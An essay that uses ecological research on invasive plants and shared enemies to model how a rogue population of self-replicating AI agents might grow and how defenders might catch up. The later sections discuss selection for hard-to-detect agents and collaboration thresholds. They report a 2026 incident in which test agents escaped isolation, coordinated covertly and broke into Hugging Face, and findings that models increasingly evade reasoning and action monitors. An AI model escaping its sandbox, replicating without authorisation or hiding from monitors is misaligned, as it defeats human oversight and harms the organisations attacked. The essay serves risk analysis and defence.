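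Arctic hares in Newfoundland once lived in woodland as well as on tundra, but they disappeared from the woods after people introduced the snowshoe hare. In 1967, Bergerud suggested that the abundant snowshoe hares had fed a growing population of lynx, which then killed off the arctic hares in the forest. The disappearance had looked like the result of competition between two similar animals.

Holt (1977) used this case in *Predation, Apparent Competition, and the Structure of Prey Communities* to introduce the idea of apparent competition. Two species that never compete for food or space can still reduce each other's numbers, because each helps to feed an enemy that attacks both. Holt and Bonsall (2017) report in *Apparent Competition* that later fieldwork pointed to red foxes more than lynx, but the explanation is otherwise the same. They also cite a review of seashore experiments, about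 a quarter of which found apparent competition.

Becoming rare normally protects a species from a specialist enemy, but that protection disappears if the enemy has a second host. The ecologist Alfred Lotka described this in the 1920s using fisheries as an example. Nobody would send out a boat to catch only a rare fish, but boats that go out for a common fish keep catching the rare one too.

In 2006, Eppinga and colleagues applied similar reasoning to marram grass, a European dune grass that has invaded the Californian coast. Escape from soil enemies did not explain its success there, and the researchers proposed that it gathers local soil pathogens that harm native plants more than they harm marram grass. In 2009, Kelly and colleagues described how native parasites can multiply on an introduced host and then return to native hosts in greater numbers. Some ecologists call this "spillback"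 and keep "spillover" for enemies that arrived with the invader, but the harm to natives can be the same.

Vestergård and colleagues judged in 2015 that evidence for Eppinga's hypothesis was scarce. Their main example was *Chromolaena odorata*, a shrub that has invaded much of the Old World tropics. It promotes the growth of soil *Fusarium* fungi that cause disease in native plants. The best-studied animal case is the grey squirrel in Britain, according to a review led by Strauss (2012). Grey squirrels carry a pox virus that does them little harm but usually kills native red squirrels.

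### Why fast growth might be enough

Dickie and colleagues argue that new enemies should often help the invader, because many invaders grow fast, reach high densities and put little into defence. These invaders feed large populations of generalist enemies but outgrow the damage, which slower-growing natives can't do.

Their model contains a native plant, an invader and enemies that attack both. The two plants do not compete, so without enemies each reaches its own carrying capacity. The native has the higher carrying capacity and the invader has the higher growth rate. In the simulation, the native coexists with the enemies until the invader arrives, and then the native's numbers fall sharply.

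A small example with made-up values helps to explain the fall. Each plant's density settles where its growth just replaces what the enemies eat:

r × (1 − density / K) = a × N

As in the earlier model, r is the growth rate, K is the carrying capacity, a is the attack rate and N is the enemy density. The native has r = 0.20 and K = 100, the invader has r = 0.36 and K = 60, and a is 0.01 for both. Enemy density stays constant when the enemies have 40 plants in total to feed on.

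| | Native | Invader | Enemies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both plants, no enemies | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| Native and enemies, before the invasion | 40 | 0 | 12 |
| Both plants and enemies | 10 | 30 | 18 |

The invader's arrival raises the number of enemies from 12 to 18, and 18 enemies remove plants at a rate of 0.18. The invader's growth matches that loss when it is at half its carrying capacity (0.36 × 0.5). The native can grow at 0.20 at most, so its growth matches the loss only when it has fallen to a tenth of its carrying capacity.

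A higher carrying capacity barely helps the native, because it only reduces crowding, and a plant that enemies keep scarce is not crowded. Doubling the native's carrying capacity to 200 would raise its final density from 10 to about 11. Doubling the invader's growth rate would eliminate the native, because the invader alone would then support 24 enemies and the native can withstand at most r / a = 0.20 / 0.01 = 20.

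Holt had already identified this ratio, r / a, as what determines which species persists. This weakens the argument about fast growth, because poor defences raise a. If the enemies in the example attacked the invader twice as readily as the native, the native would settle at about 23 and the invader at about 9. A fast-growing invader therefore does better than the native only if its extra growth outweighs its weaker defences.

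The enemies in the example raise the invader's share of the plants from 38 to 75 per cent, but they halve its density, from 60 to 30. To increase its numbers, they would have to free light, water or space that the native had been using and the invader could take over. The basic model leaves out this competition, although Dickie and colleagues provide an interactive version in which users can add it. The basic model therefore gives stronger support for the idea that shared enemies can make an invasion more harmful to natives than for the idea that they can make the invader more abundant.

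### Shared insects in New Zealand

The largest experimental test found that introduced plants fed more herbivores, but did not find that this harmed their neighbours. For *Exotic plants accumulate and share herbivores yet dominate communities via rapid growth* (2021), Allen, Waller and colleagues set up 160 large outdoor pots under mesh cages. Each pot held eight plant species drawn from 19 native and 20 introduced species, and 90 per cent of the introduced species were known as harmful weeds. Herbivores lived in half the pots, and the team regularly removed them from the rest. Twenty herbivore species established, including aphids, slugs and root-feeding grubs. The team harvested the plants after a year.

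The herbivores used 33 per cent of the introduced plants they could have fed on, compared with 24 per cent of the native ones. Where a herbivore species fed on a plant, the total weight of its members was 72 per cent higher on introduced plants than on native ones. This was probably because introduced plants were bigger, since the weight of herbivores per gram of plant was about the same on both.

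Allen and colleagues used an index of the potential for apparent competition to estimate how much plants might harm each other through shared herbivores. Suppose a pot contains 100 milligrams of one aphid species, 90 on an invader and 10 on a native. The index attributes 90 per cent of the aphid pressure on the native to the invader, and 10 per cent of the pressure on the invader to the native. The researchers then weighted these values by the amount of herbivore each plant carried. Introduced plants scored 14 times as high as native plants.

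That score measures an opportunity for harm, but plants that shared more herbivores with their neighbours had no more leaf damage. They did weigh less, but the pattern was similar in pots with few herbivores, so the shared herbivores were probably not the cause.

If anything, the direct effects of herbivores favoured the native plants. Introduced plants weighed 31 per cent less in pots with herbivores than in those without, while native plants weighed about the same in both. Introduced plants were on average 5.7 times as heavy as native ones without herbivores and 3.8 times as heavy with them, though the weights varied so much that neither difference was statistically significant. Introduced plants dominated the pots either way, and Allen and colleagues concluded that generalist insects and slugs were unlikely to matter much to these invasions, directly or indirectly.

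Dickie, Allen and Waller all worked on this experiment, and their later argument goes beyond their own data on herbivores. One year may have been too short for the indirect effects to appear, since they should build up as enemies multiply. But the cages kept out the birds, wasps and other predators that limit herbivores outdoors, which should have made spillover easier to detect.

### Shared fungi in the roots

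Evidence on soil pathogens from the same set of plants gives more support to the idea that new enemies can help the invader. In *Asymmetric sharing of generalist pathogens between exotic and native plants*, Waller, Allen and colleagues (2024) identified fungi from DNA in the roots of plants in 80 of the mixed communities and kept only those that a reference database lists as probable pathogens. Introduced plants carried a higher proportion of generalist pathogens than natives did, yet outperformed the natives. Natives competed less well where they and the introduced plants shared more of their pathogens.

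The researchers also grew each species separately and got a different result. *Asymmetric pathogen spillover favors exotic plants over natives* (2021), an earlier version of the paper, reports that introduced plants growing only with their own kind suffered more than natives did from the soil organisms they had gathered. From that experiment alone, one would expect soil pathogens to hold the invaders back.

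Both results can be right, because a plant in a mixture also benefits from its competitors' losses. Suppose the fungi that an invader gathers cut its own growth by 30 per cent and that of natives by 50 per cent. In a pot with only its own kind, the invader grows 30 per cent less. Among natives, it also gets some of the light and water that the sick natives no longer take, and this gain could make up for its own loss or even exceed it.

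However, the link between shared pathogens and weak natives is a correlation. A large introduced plant fills the pot with its roots, so its fungi will reach its neighbours whether or not the fungi do any harm, and its size alone would weaken those neighbours. Fungal DNA in a root also does not show that the plant was ill.

A recent study of horseweed (*Conyza canadensis*), a North American plant that has spread around the world, supports one part of the hypothesis. *Eco-evolutionary shifts in interactions* (2026) reports that plants from the introduced range gathered more pathogens around their roots than plants from the native range, yet still grew better. Their pathogens also suppressed sibling plants less than those of native-range plants did, according to Journal of Ecology Blog's *A global invasion and divergence in plant-pathogen interactions* (2026). Horseweed may therefore carry many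 pathogens with little harm. The pathogens would give it an advantage only if they harmed native neighbours more than they harmed horseweed.

### When the fungi hurt the invader more

Crofton weed (*Ageratina adenophora*) shares many leaf fungi with its native neighbours, but the fungi seem to harm the weed more than the natives. The plant comes from Mexico and is one of the worst invasive weeds in China. Chen and colleagues collected 213 samples of fungi belonging to one large family at 18 sites in Yunnan, including 145 from the weed. They tested 131 of these on Crofton weed and 14 native species by pressing each fungus against a small wound in a healthy leaf. A week later, they measured the diseased area.

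One group of fungi, mostly *Epicoccum*, caused large spots on nearly every plant. Two apparently new species, which the team found only at invaded sites, badly damaged Crofton weed but had little effect on most natives. A few fungi harmed the natives more, but the weed was generally harmed most. Chen and colleagues therefore think these fungi are unlikely to give Crofton weed an advantage and may eventually slow or stop its spread. They still regard the weed as a dangerous reservoir, because a large stand can keep supplying generalist fungi to nearby plants.

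Their conclusion may be right, but leaf spot size isn't enough to establish it. Spot size is a closer measure of the attack rate, a, than of the ratio r / a. If a fungus does three times as much damage to Crofton weed as to a native, but the weed replaces lost leaves five times as fast, the weed can still fare better than the native. The wounds also let the fungi past the outer surface of the leaf, which might otherwise have kept some fungi out of some plants.

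### How to tell the two outcomes apart

Dickie and colleagues expect their argument to apply to most well-established, widespread invaders that produce a lot of vegetation. An invader that grows slowly or stays sparse is unlikely to feed enough extra enemies to affect its neighbours. The natives must also be suitable hosts, which is more likely if they are related to the invader, and they must be exposed when the enemies are abundant. A native that dies back before the enemies reach their peak may escape most of the harm. Generalist enemies are the most likely to spread to natives, but an enemy with a few hosts may harm each one more than an enemy that spreads its attacks over many.

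Counting the enemies on an invader can't show whether they help or hinder it, because both begin with enemies accumulating. Spraying the invader to see whether it grows better isn't enough either. In the example above, removing the enemies doubles the invader's density, even though the enemies had raised its share of the plants. For the same reason, the fungicide trials on stiltgrass, in which the sprayed plants grew larger, are compatible with either outcome.

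A more informative experiment would remove the enemies from whole mixed plots and follow the invader's share of the vegetation. The share would rise if the enemies had been holding the invader back and fall if they had been helping it against the natives. By this measure, the New Zealand herbivores slightly hindered the introduced plants, whose average weight advantage was larger without herbivores. Treating similar communities with fungicide would test whether the root fungi instead help the introduced plants.

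Researchers also need plots without the invader, some with enemies and some without, to separate spillover from ordinary competition. In the example, the native loses 30 plants when the invader arrives if enemies are present, and none if they are absent. If it lost 30 plants in both cases, the cause would be competition. Holt describes a simpler experiment on two species of water flea that rarely live in the same ponds. The smaller species thrived in cages in ponds full of the larger one, so competition was weak or absent. A predatory crustacean in those ponds, which feeds mainly on the smaller species, was probably keeping it out.

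These experiments need to run long enough for enemy numbers to adjust, and longer still where populations rise and fall in cycles. Abrams, Holt and Roth's *Apparent competition or apparent mutualism* found in mathematical models that cycles usually weaken apparent competition and can reverse it. When it is reversed, removing one prey species lowers the average numbers of the other, so removing an invader could reduce the numbers of a native species that shares its enemy.

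## Does the comparison with rogue AI hold?

Unlike native enemies, which feed on an invader without aiming to control it, people would deliberately try to shut down AI systems that run without permission. Whether enemy accumulation is a useful guide to their success depends on how a population of such systems would grow and what would increase its losses.

### What counts as a rogue AI population

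A rogue AI population is a set of AI systems that run without authorisation and can add more systems to the set. This definition is adapted from *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026), which counts active systems rather than machines or files. If an agent copies a model onto a second computer and nothing starts running there, the population has not grown. A controller and its helpers count as one unit if they act as one system.

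The population gains members when existing ones start new systems or recruit ones already running, as happened in the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents. It loses members when they use up their computing budget, lose access to a machine, or are found and shut down. The removal rate is the share lost in a given period for any of these reasons.

Researchers have shown in controlled tests that AI agents can replicate, most recently in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). But replication alone is not enough for a self-sustaining population, just as it is not enough for an insect to lay eggs on a new plant, because additions also have to keep up with losses.

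### The dispute over evolving AI

In April 2026, virus evolution researcher Viktor Müller, AI researcher Luc Steels and theoretical biologist Eörs Szathmáry warned in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that AI systems may soon undergo Darwinian evolution. Their abstract distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide which systems get copied, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection comes from an open environment and human control erodes.

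In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) think regulators need a way to tell when a system has crossed from one to the other. They would check whether the system can create new instances by itself, whether changes to its memory, tools or code persist, whether anything keeps producing new variants, whether some variants do better than others, and whether it has access to resources such as cloud computers.

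*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, warns that any attempt to control reproduction will select most strongly for traits that enable escape, unless the control is perfect. Antibiotics select for resistant bacteria in this way, and pesticides select for resistant pests. This is the warning most relevant to whether defenders would catch up with rogue AI.

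In a made-up example, defenders sweep repeatedly through a population of 10,000 agents, 100 of which happen to be hard to detect. Each sweep removes 90 per cent of the ordinary agents but only 10 per cent of the hard-to-detect ones, and no new agents appear between sweeps.

| Sweep | Agents before the sweep | Share that are hidden | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1% | 89% |
| 2 | 1,080 | 8% | 83% |
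| 3 | 180 | 45% | 54% |
| 4 | 83 | 88% | 20% |

The defenders are as good in the fourth sweep as in the first, but they can't find most of the remaining agents. They have still removed more than 99 per cent of the population. The selection matters more if the 67 survivors can multiply, and if the systems they add are as well hidden as the survivors.

*How to Use a Chemotherapeutic Agent*, a paper on drug resistance in patients, describes a belief in agriculture that chemicals keep working for longer if farmers use them to contain pests rather than eradicate them. One reason this might work is that pests still susceptible to the chemical survive and compete with resistant ones. Containment looks less promising against rogue AI, because defenders would have to leave some of the agents running, and the ordinary agents would hold back the hidden ones only if both were competing for the same scarce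 computers.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry disputed the warning in *Domesticated, not feral*, a letter that PNAS published in July 2026. He argues there, and at greater length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, that companies, regulators and customers all favour obedient and helpful AI systems, so AI has so far evolved much as dogs did, under human selection. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had mentioned the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that repeatedly rewrites its own coding agents, as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry replies that the program keeps or discards each version according to coding tests that people chose.

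Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had also argued that domestication is a poor comparison. Breeders selected cattle and crops for traits that did not make them harder to control, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, which might make it harder to control. Boudry answers that chess computers have become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. This is not very reassuring, since a chess program can only choose moves, while the agents in question can write code and use networks.

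In *Reply to Boudry*, published in the same journal, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) say that people can judge a complex AI system only by how it behaves, and that behavioural tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. They accept that the replication shown so far did not come from evolution, but think it allows uncontrolled evolution to begin. Because the worst outcomes are so bad, they want regulation before the risk is plainly imminent. Boudry objects in *What Does AI Want?* that precaution can itself cause harm, such as deaths from air pollution where countries avoided nuclear power. But Boudry supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents.

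The two sides therefore disagree much more about how close a Darwinian regime is than about what it would be like. In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), Boudry and Simon Friederich already accepted that superintelligent AI systems reproducing without supervision could be a grave danger. Boudry also agrees that such systems would be very hard to eradicate, because every attempt would favour the systems that evade it.

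Boudry is more optimistic about the arms race that would follow. Computer viruses give their makers a temporary advantage, but defenders update their protection long before the viruses infect every computer. Similarly, parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. I put more weight on the virus example than on the parasite one, because a species can survive while many of its populations collapse, as happened to one of Australia's monitor lizards when cane toads arrived.

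Much of the exchange is about whether AI systems would acquire selfish drives. Boudry thinks this would take thousands of generations of blind selection unless someone programmed the drives in. But a rogue population could grow without such drives. If agents add other agents because it helps with a task, the population will grow as long as additions exceed losses.

### How collaboration creates a threshold

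Crawley and Tanaka's model deals with additions and losses directly and leaves evolution out. In its simplest version, each agent works alone:

change in N during one attempt = N × (κ × q − μ)

Each agent's attempt to add others succeeds with probability q, and each success adds κ agents on average. The removal rate, μ, is the share of agents lost in the time an attempt takes. The number of agents, N, grows if q is greater than μ / κ. Starting with ten times as many agents makes both additions and losses ten times as large, so it doesn't affect whether the population grows.

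In the second version, all the agents work together on one attempt. If it succeeds, each of them can add κ agents. The chance of success, p, now depends on how many agents there are, and the equation becomes

change in N during one attempt = N × (κ × p(N) − μ)

To work out how p rises with N, Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible steps. If each step leads to two more, searching one level deeper takes about twice the work, so a population twice as large can go one level deeper. They assume that each extra level solves the same fraction of the cases that are still unsolved. This gives

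p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (N / N₀)^(−β)

where p₀ is the success rate measured in a test with N₀ agents. The exponent β is the collaboration gain, which sets how quickly failures become rarer as agents are added. The population breaks even when p(N) equals μ / κ, which happens at

threshold = N₀ × [(1 − p₀) / (1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

In their example, 16 agents succeed 10 per cent of the time, the break-even rate is 20 per cent and β is 0.035. The threshold is then 16 × (0.90 / 0.80)^(1/0.035), or about 463 agents. With that value of β, each doubling of the population makes failure only 2.4 per cent less likely, but the reductions compound. The table uses their formula with κ set to 1, so a successful attempt doubles the population before losses.

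| Agents | Chance of success | Average additions per 100 agents | Losses per 100 agents | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | 10 | 20 | −10 |
| 100 | 16% | 16 | 20 | −4 |
| 463 | 20% | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 28% | 28 | 20 | +8 |
| 1,000,000 | 39% | 39 | 20 | +19 |

A laboratory that tested 16 agents would see their number shrink and might conclude that the model was safe, even though a population of 10,000 copies of the same model would grow.

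Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Clyde Allee, who reported with Bowen in 1932 that goldfish survive longer in a group than alone. It is one reason many introductions of plants and animals fail, since a few founders may not find mates. In this respect a rogue AI population would resemble an introduced species quite closely.

The threshold is extremely sensitive to its inputs because the formula raises a ratio to the power 1/β, which is about 29 here.

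| Change to the example | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 463 |
| Removal rate halved | 16 |
| Removal rate raised by half | about 21,000 |
| Removal rate doubled | about 1.7 million |
| Success of 16 agents raised from 0.10 to 0.15 | about 90 |
| Collaboration gain lowered to 0.025 | about 1,800 |
| Collaboration gain raised to 0.069 | about 88 |

The last two rows use the lowest and highest values that Crawley and Tanaka estimated from OpenAI's results on SEC-Bench Pro, a test of whether agents can exploit known software flaws. Each estimate rests on three data points, for 1, 4 and 16 agents, and the test did not involve adding agents to a population. Crawley and Tanaka present the model as a framework for discussion rather than a forecast, so 463 is not a prediction of the population size at which real agents would take off.

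The threshold might not exist in this form. The example assumes that doubling the population doubles the useful work. If agents duplicate some of each other's work, so that doubling the population increases useful work by only about 65 per cent, the threshold rises to 1,714. If agents in large groups interfere with one another, the population might grow only when its size is within a certain range, which is 761 to 2,610 agents in one of Crawley and Tanaka's variants. They point out that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, while its published results on cybersecurity tasks cover teams of at most 16. They propose testing gradually larger populations in controlled settings and repeating the tests for each new generation of models.

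The model is encouraging for defenders in two ways. Only the ratio of μ to κ matters for the threshold, so halving the number of agents that each success adds is as good as doubling the removal rate, and defenders can work on whichever is easier. Once a population of agents starts to shrink, it should also lose a larger share of its members with each attempt, whereas a thinning plant population usually becomes safer from disease. If defenders in the example raise the removal rate from 0.20 to 0.30, a population of 10,000 loses about 2 per cent of its members per attempt, but once it has fallen to 1,000 it loses about 8 per cent.

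The encouraging result depends on the removal rate staying the same as the population shrinks, and the rate may fall if the last agents are the hardest to find. The four sweeps leave 67 survivors, far below the threshold of 463. But because the sweeps select for escape, most of the survivors are hidden agents. If hiding only halved their removal rate, their threshold would be 16, and they could grow back.

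### An illustration of catching up

As an introduced species gathers enemies, its losses rise over time, but Crawley and Tanaka keep the removal rate constant. In the following illustration, the removal rate rises. The numbers are made up, and the agents act independently, so there is no threshold.

Agents add new agents at a rate of 0.30 per existing agent per day. Defenders remove them at a rate of 0.10 per day at first, which leaves a gap of 0.20. Removals then rise by a fixed amount, s, each day. The gap closes after 0.20 / s days, and by then the population has multiplied by

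e^(0.20² / 2s)

| Daily rise in removals | Days until the gap closes | Growth by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 20 | about 7-fold |
| 0.005 | 40 | about 55-fold |
| 0.002 | 100 | about 22,000-fold |
| 0.001 | 200 | about 485 million-fold |

Defenders who improve a tenth as fast take ten times as long to close the gap, but the population they face at the end is about 66 million times as large. A hundred agents would become about 740 in the first row and more than 48 billion in the last. The agents would run out of computers well before that, and their growth would stop as an invader's does when it fills the available ground. The gap would then close because fewer agents were being added, while the defenders were still far behind.

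The population peaks on the day the gap closes. If removals keep rising at the same pace, the population takes just as long to shrink back to its original size, so the first case lasts about 40 days in all.

Narrowing the initial gap helps disproportionately because the formula squares it. If defenders began with a removal rate of 0.20 instead of 0.10, the gap in the slowest case would close in 100 days, after about 150-fold growth instead of 485 million-fold.

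The agents might also improve, as the invaders do in Sheppard and colleagues' model of evolving enemies. If the removal rate rises by 0.01 a day and the addition rate by 0.005, the gap between them closes half as fast, and the population grows 55-fold instead of sevenfold. If both rates rise by the same amount, the gap never closes.

### What defenders have that native enemies lack

The largest difference is that defenders can prepare in advance. Natural selection cannot prepare an insect for a plant that has not arrived, so the insect's first generation on the plant must rely on traits it already has. Rana and Singh would require developers to keep records of how each agent descends from earlier ones, sign agents with signatures they can later revoke, and run shutdown tests in advance. In the illustration, preparing before any agent goes rogue would mean a higher starting removal rate.

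Defenders can also share what works. A security team that finds a way to detect rogue agents can send the method to every other team that day, whereas the short beaks of Florida's soapberry bugs have not helped soapberry bugs in the Bahamas. The rise in the removal rate then depends on how many teams install the method, and getting it installed can take far longer than finding it did.

Native enemies have an advantage over human defenders because they multiply by feeding on the invader. A larger invader population can support more insects, so the pressure on it can rise without anyone planning it. A security team that can shut down 100 agents a day removes 10 per cent of a population of 1,000, but only 1 per cent of a population of 10,000. To keep the removal rate constant, as Crawley and Tanaka assume, defenders would have to expand as fast as the rogue population does. Boudry expects docile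 AI systems to do much of this work. They could also be copied quickly, if their owners supply the computers and can trust them.

Even well-intentioned defenders also may not reduce the number of rogue agents. Like the black snakes that stopped eating cane toads, a company that blocks rogue agents from its own machines and tells nobody is safer, but the agents can continue elsewhere.

The warning about counting enemies also applies to rogue AI. The number of firms, tools or rules directed at it could grow for years without raising the removal rate. For example, ten tools may remove hardly more agents than one if they all detect the same easily found ones.

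### What rogue AI has that invaders lack

Introduced plants can evolve defences, but slowly, because each plant can inherit only what its parents carried. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, evolving AI could pass on traits that a system acquired during its existence, and could improve by design instead of waiting for useful mutations. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this to bacteria that pick up resistance genes from quite different bacteria. An AI system might work out what it needs to survive, then find code that provides it.

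If one agent finds a way past a defence, every agent in contact with it could soon have the same method. Generation time, which sets the pace of evolution in plants and insects, would matter much less. This is the main reason not to apply the biological timescales to rogue AI. An introduced plant takes two or three centuries to gather as many enemies as the plants around it, and that time depends on how often insects meet it, how quickly they breed and how trade moves them around. None of these limits applies to software or to the people trying to remove it.

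However, if rogue agents all copy the same model and methods, they will be uniform, as American maize was before the blight of 1970, and one fix might work against all of them. Defenders might also be able to use the channels through which agents share discoveries, as researchers used contact between tawny crazy ants by releasing infected workers, which the other ants accepted. A rogue population might avoid these risks by varying its members or splitting into separate groups, but it would lose some of the benefit of collaboration.

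Rogue agents could also act against the defenders. An AI system could in principle learn how defenders detect it, mislead them or interfere with their tools, whereas a plant can release toxins but cannot work out which neighbour threatens it most. Müller and colleagues think deception would give AI systems leverage over people, while Boudry replies that today's models only appear to deceive, since they have no interests of their own to serve. That distinction matters for predicting whether AI systems would try to escape, but it matters less to a defender who acts on a false report, because the agent stays online in either case.

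Finally, native enemies such as leaf-mining moths have no deadline for spreading onto an introduced tree. They could take 50 years or 300, and many invaders never come under control at all. Defenders against rogue AI might have limited time. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research points out that AI systems and people depend on some of the same resources, so a population that replicates efficiently would eventually take some that people need. If that happened on day 100 of the slowest case in the illustration, removals would still be rising on schedule but would be only two-thirds of additions.

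## How long would defenders need to catch up with rogue AI?

The catch-up illustration used made-up speeds for how fast defenders improve. Real data are scarce because nobody has yet had to stop an AI population that spreads on its own. But researchers and companies have recorded how long parts of that job take, and the times range from a few hours to several years.

A full response has five steps:

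- notice that unauthorised systems are running
- understand what they are doing and how they got there
- write a fix for the weakness they used
- install the fix on every machine that has the weakness
- remove the systems that are already running

The order of these steps can vary. A company that owns the machines can switch them off before it understands the problem, and a fix can exist before the outbreak starts. Installing a fix mainly makes it harder for agents to add other agents, and only the final step raises the removal rate.

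### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

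This case favoured the defenders. OpenAI had launched the agents and could stop them by ending the test, so they were not a self-sustaining population. The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's technical report and METR's investigation. The date of the first action against Hugging Face comes from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarises Hugging Face's own account.

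| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first message for other agents | |
| 26 May | Got unauthorised internet access | Around this time, an OpenAI team saw some of the activity |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network | Staff investigated an alert but advised that there was no need to stop the test |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded an internal service | OpenAI investigated and rebuilt the service |
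| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Regained internet access and set up new message boards | |
| 9 July | Took their first action in the Hugging Face intrusion | |
| 11 July | Got into Hugging Face's production systems | |
| 13 July | Took their last action there | Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents |
| 19 July | Took over an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI investigated an alert and began stopping the tests |
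| 20 July | | OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in |
| 23 July | | OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the main model's family |
| 29 July | | OpenAI found and shut down one more version |

The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted about four and a half days. The alert that made OpenAI act came 11 days after the agents regained internet access, and OpenAI made the link with Hugging Face 55 days after the first sighting in May.

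Better sensors would have shortened this delay less than one might expect. OpenAI's monitoring tool had already raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff who investigated it found that agents were using an improvised message board. But the people who led the response to the July outage did not realise what the board meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

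Hugging Face was faster, locking the agents out within about two and a half days of their entry into its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI. Hugging Face could tell that the intruder was a system of AI agents, but did not name an owner. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, the two companies compared evidence and found that they were investigating the same agents.

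A fuller account took another five weeks. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits to review roughly 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were so long that the team had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes that the team sometimes took a while to catch.

METR could not explain the largest drop in the number of agents. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many agents on the message board stopped at once. The 11 agents that METR ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack had all stopped by early that day. METR thinks an outside process probably killed them. The shutdown was probably not a deliberate response to the attack, because OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until eight days later. If the agents had not stopped by luck, the lockout on 13 July might have been harder.

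The agents organised themselves much faster than people responded. Within three hours of the first post on the main message board, 53 agents had posted. Once they could run commands on one Hugging Face server, they needed less than 13 hours to gain high-level control across several groups of machines. When OpenAI finally acted, it took about five and a half hours from the alert on 19 July to stop the first tests. That is quick for a company, but it is nearly half the time the agents had needed to gain that control.

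OpenAI argues that the safeguards on its commercial products would have flagged the activity. It had switched them off to measure what the models could do. Detection might therefore be quicker in ordinary use, but a rogue population would probably not run under its developer's safeguards.

### Is rogue AI getting harder to notice?

Much of what investigators know about the July agents comes from the agents' written reasoning, the notes a model produces while it works on a problem. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI promises to use much more computing power to monitor such reasoning so that it can step in sooner.

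That method may be losing its value. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked. In another test, where researchers told models to escape from weak simulated test environments, recent models got past a monitor that had access only to their actions more often than earlier ones did. The institute thinks other methods cannot yet fully replace monitoring visible reasoning.

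The tests measure what models can do on request, not what they would do unprompted. They still suggest that the time needed to notice rogue agents could grow, even as defenders get faster at everything else.

AI may also help with detection, as it did at Hugging Face. *To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025) argues for a "digital immune system" of defensive models that respond before people notice a problem. Banks already use models that flag suspicious payments within milliseconds. But a bank loses little by automatically blocking a payment, whereas shutting down a research cluster over a false alarm is expensive. On 27 June the automatic part of the defence worked, but the staff on call saw no need to stop the test.

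### Writing a fix

OpenAI fixed the first weakness in about a day, opening an incident on 5 July and bringing a rebuilt service online early on 6 July. The agents then found another weakness and were back on the internet 47 hours after the rebuild.

Fixing software flaws in advance would give rogue agents fewer ways to spread, and AI has made the flaws much easier to find. Under Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, Anthropic gives security researchers access to its strongest models and scans widely used open-source software itself. It records some of the results in a public ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports the state of the project on 2 November.

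| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| All candidate flaws found | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| of which: duplicates or withdrawn | 2,073 |
| of which: not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| of which: reported but not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| of which: marked as fixed | 217 |

These counts come from VulnCheck, a security company that sells data on software flaws. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) also reports that Anthropic had recorded nearly 12,000 more findings since September but only 15 more fixes.

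Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked the figures against Anthropic's own dashboard and found a higher count there of 629 flaws for which maintainers have published a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. At 217 fixes in seven months, clearing the remaining 4,866 flaws would take about 13 years. At 629 fixes in seven months, clearing the rest of the 5,087 flaws that the dashboard lists as reported would take about four years.

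Neither figure is a good forecast. More than 60 per cent of the ledger's entries had appeared since September, which left maintainers little time to deal with them. Some reported flaws also don't need fixing. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and judged that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities.

Checking the reports takes people's time, both at Anthropic and among software maintainers. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), the company had found more than 29,000 candidate flaws by October but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. It had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them, which moved the work to the maintainers without reducing it.

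Large software companies have more staff and seem to be keeping up better. In an early update on Glasswing, Anthropic reported that one release from Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Anthropic supplies the model these companies use, so it has an interest in their success, but the number of patches in a release is easy to check.

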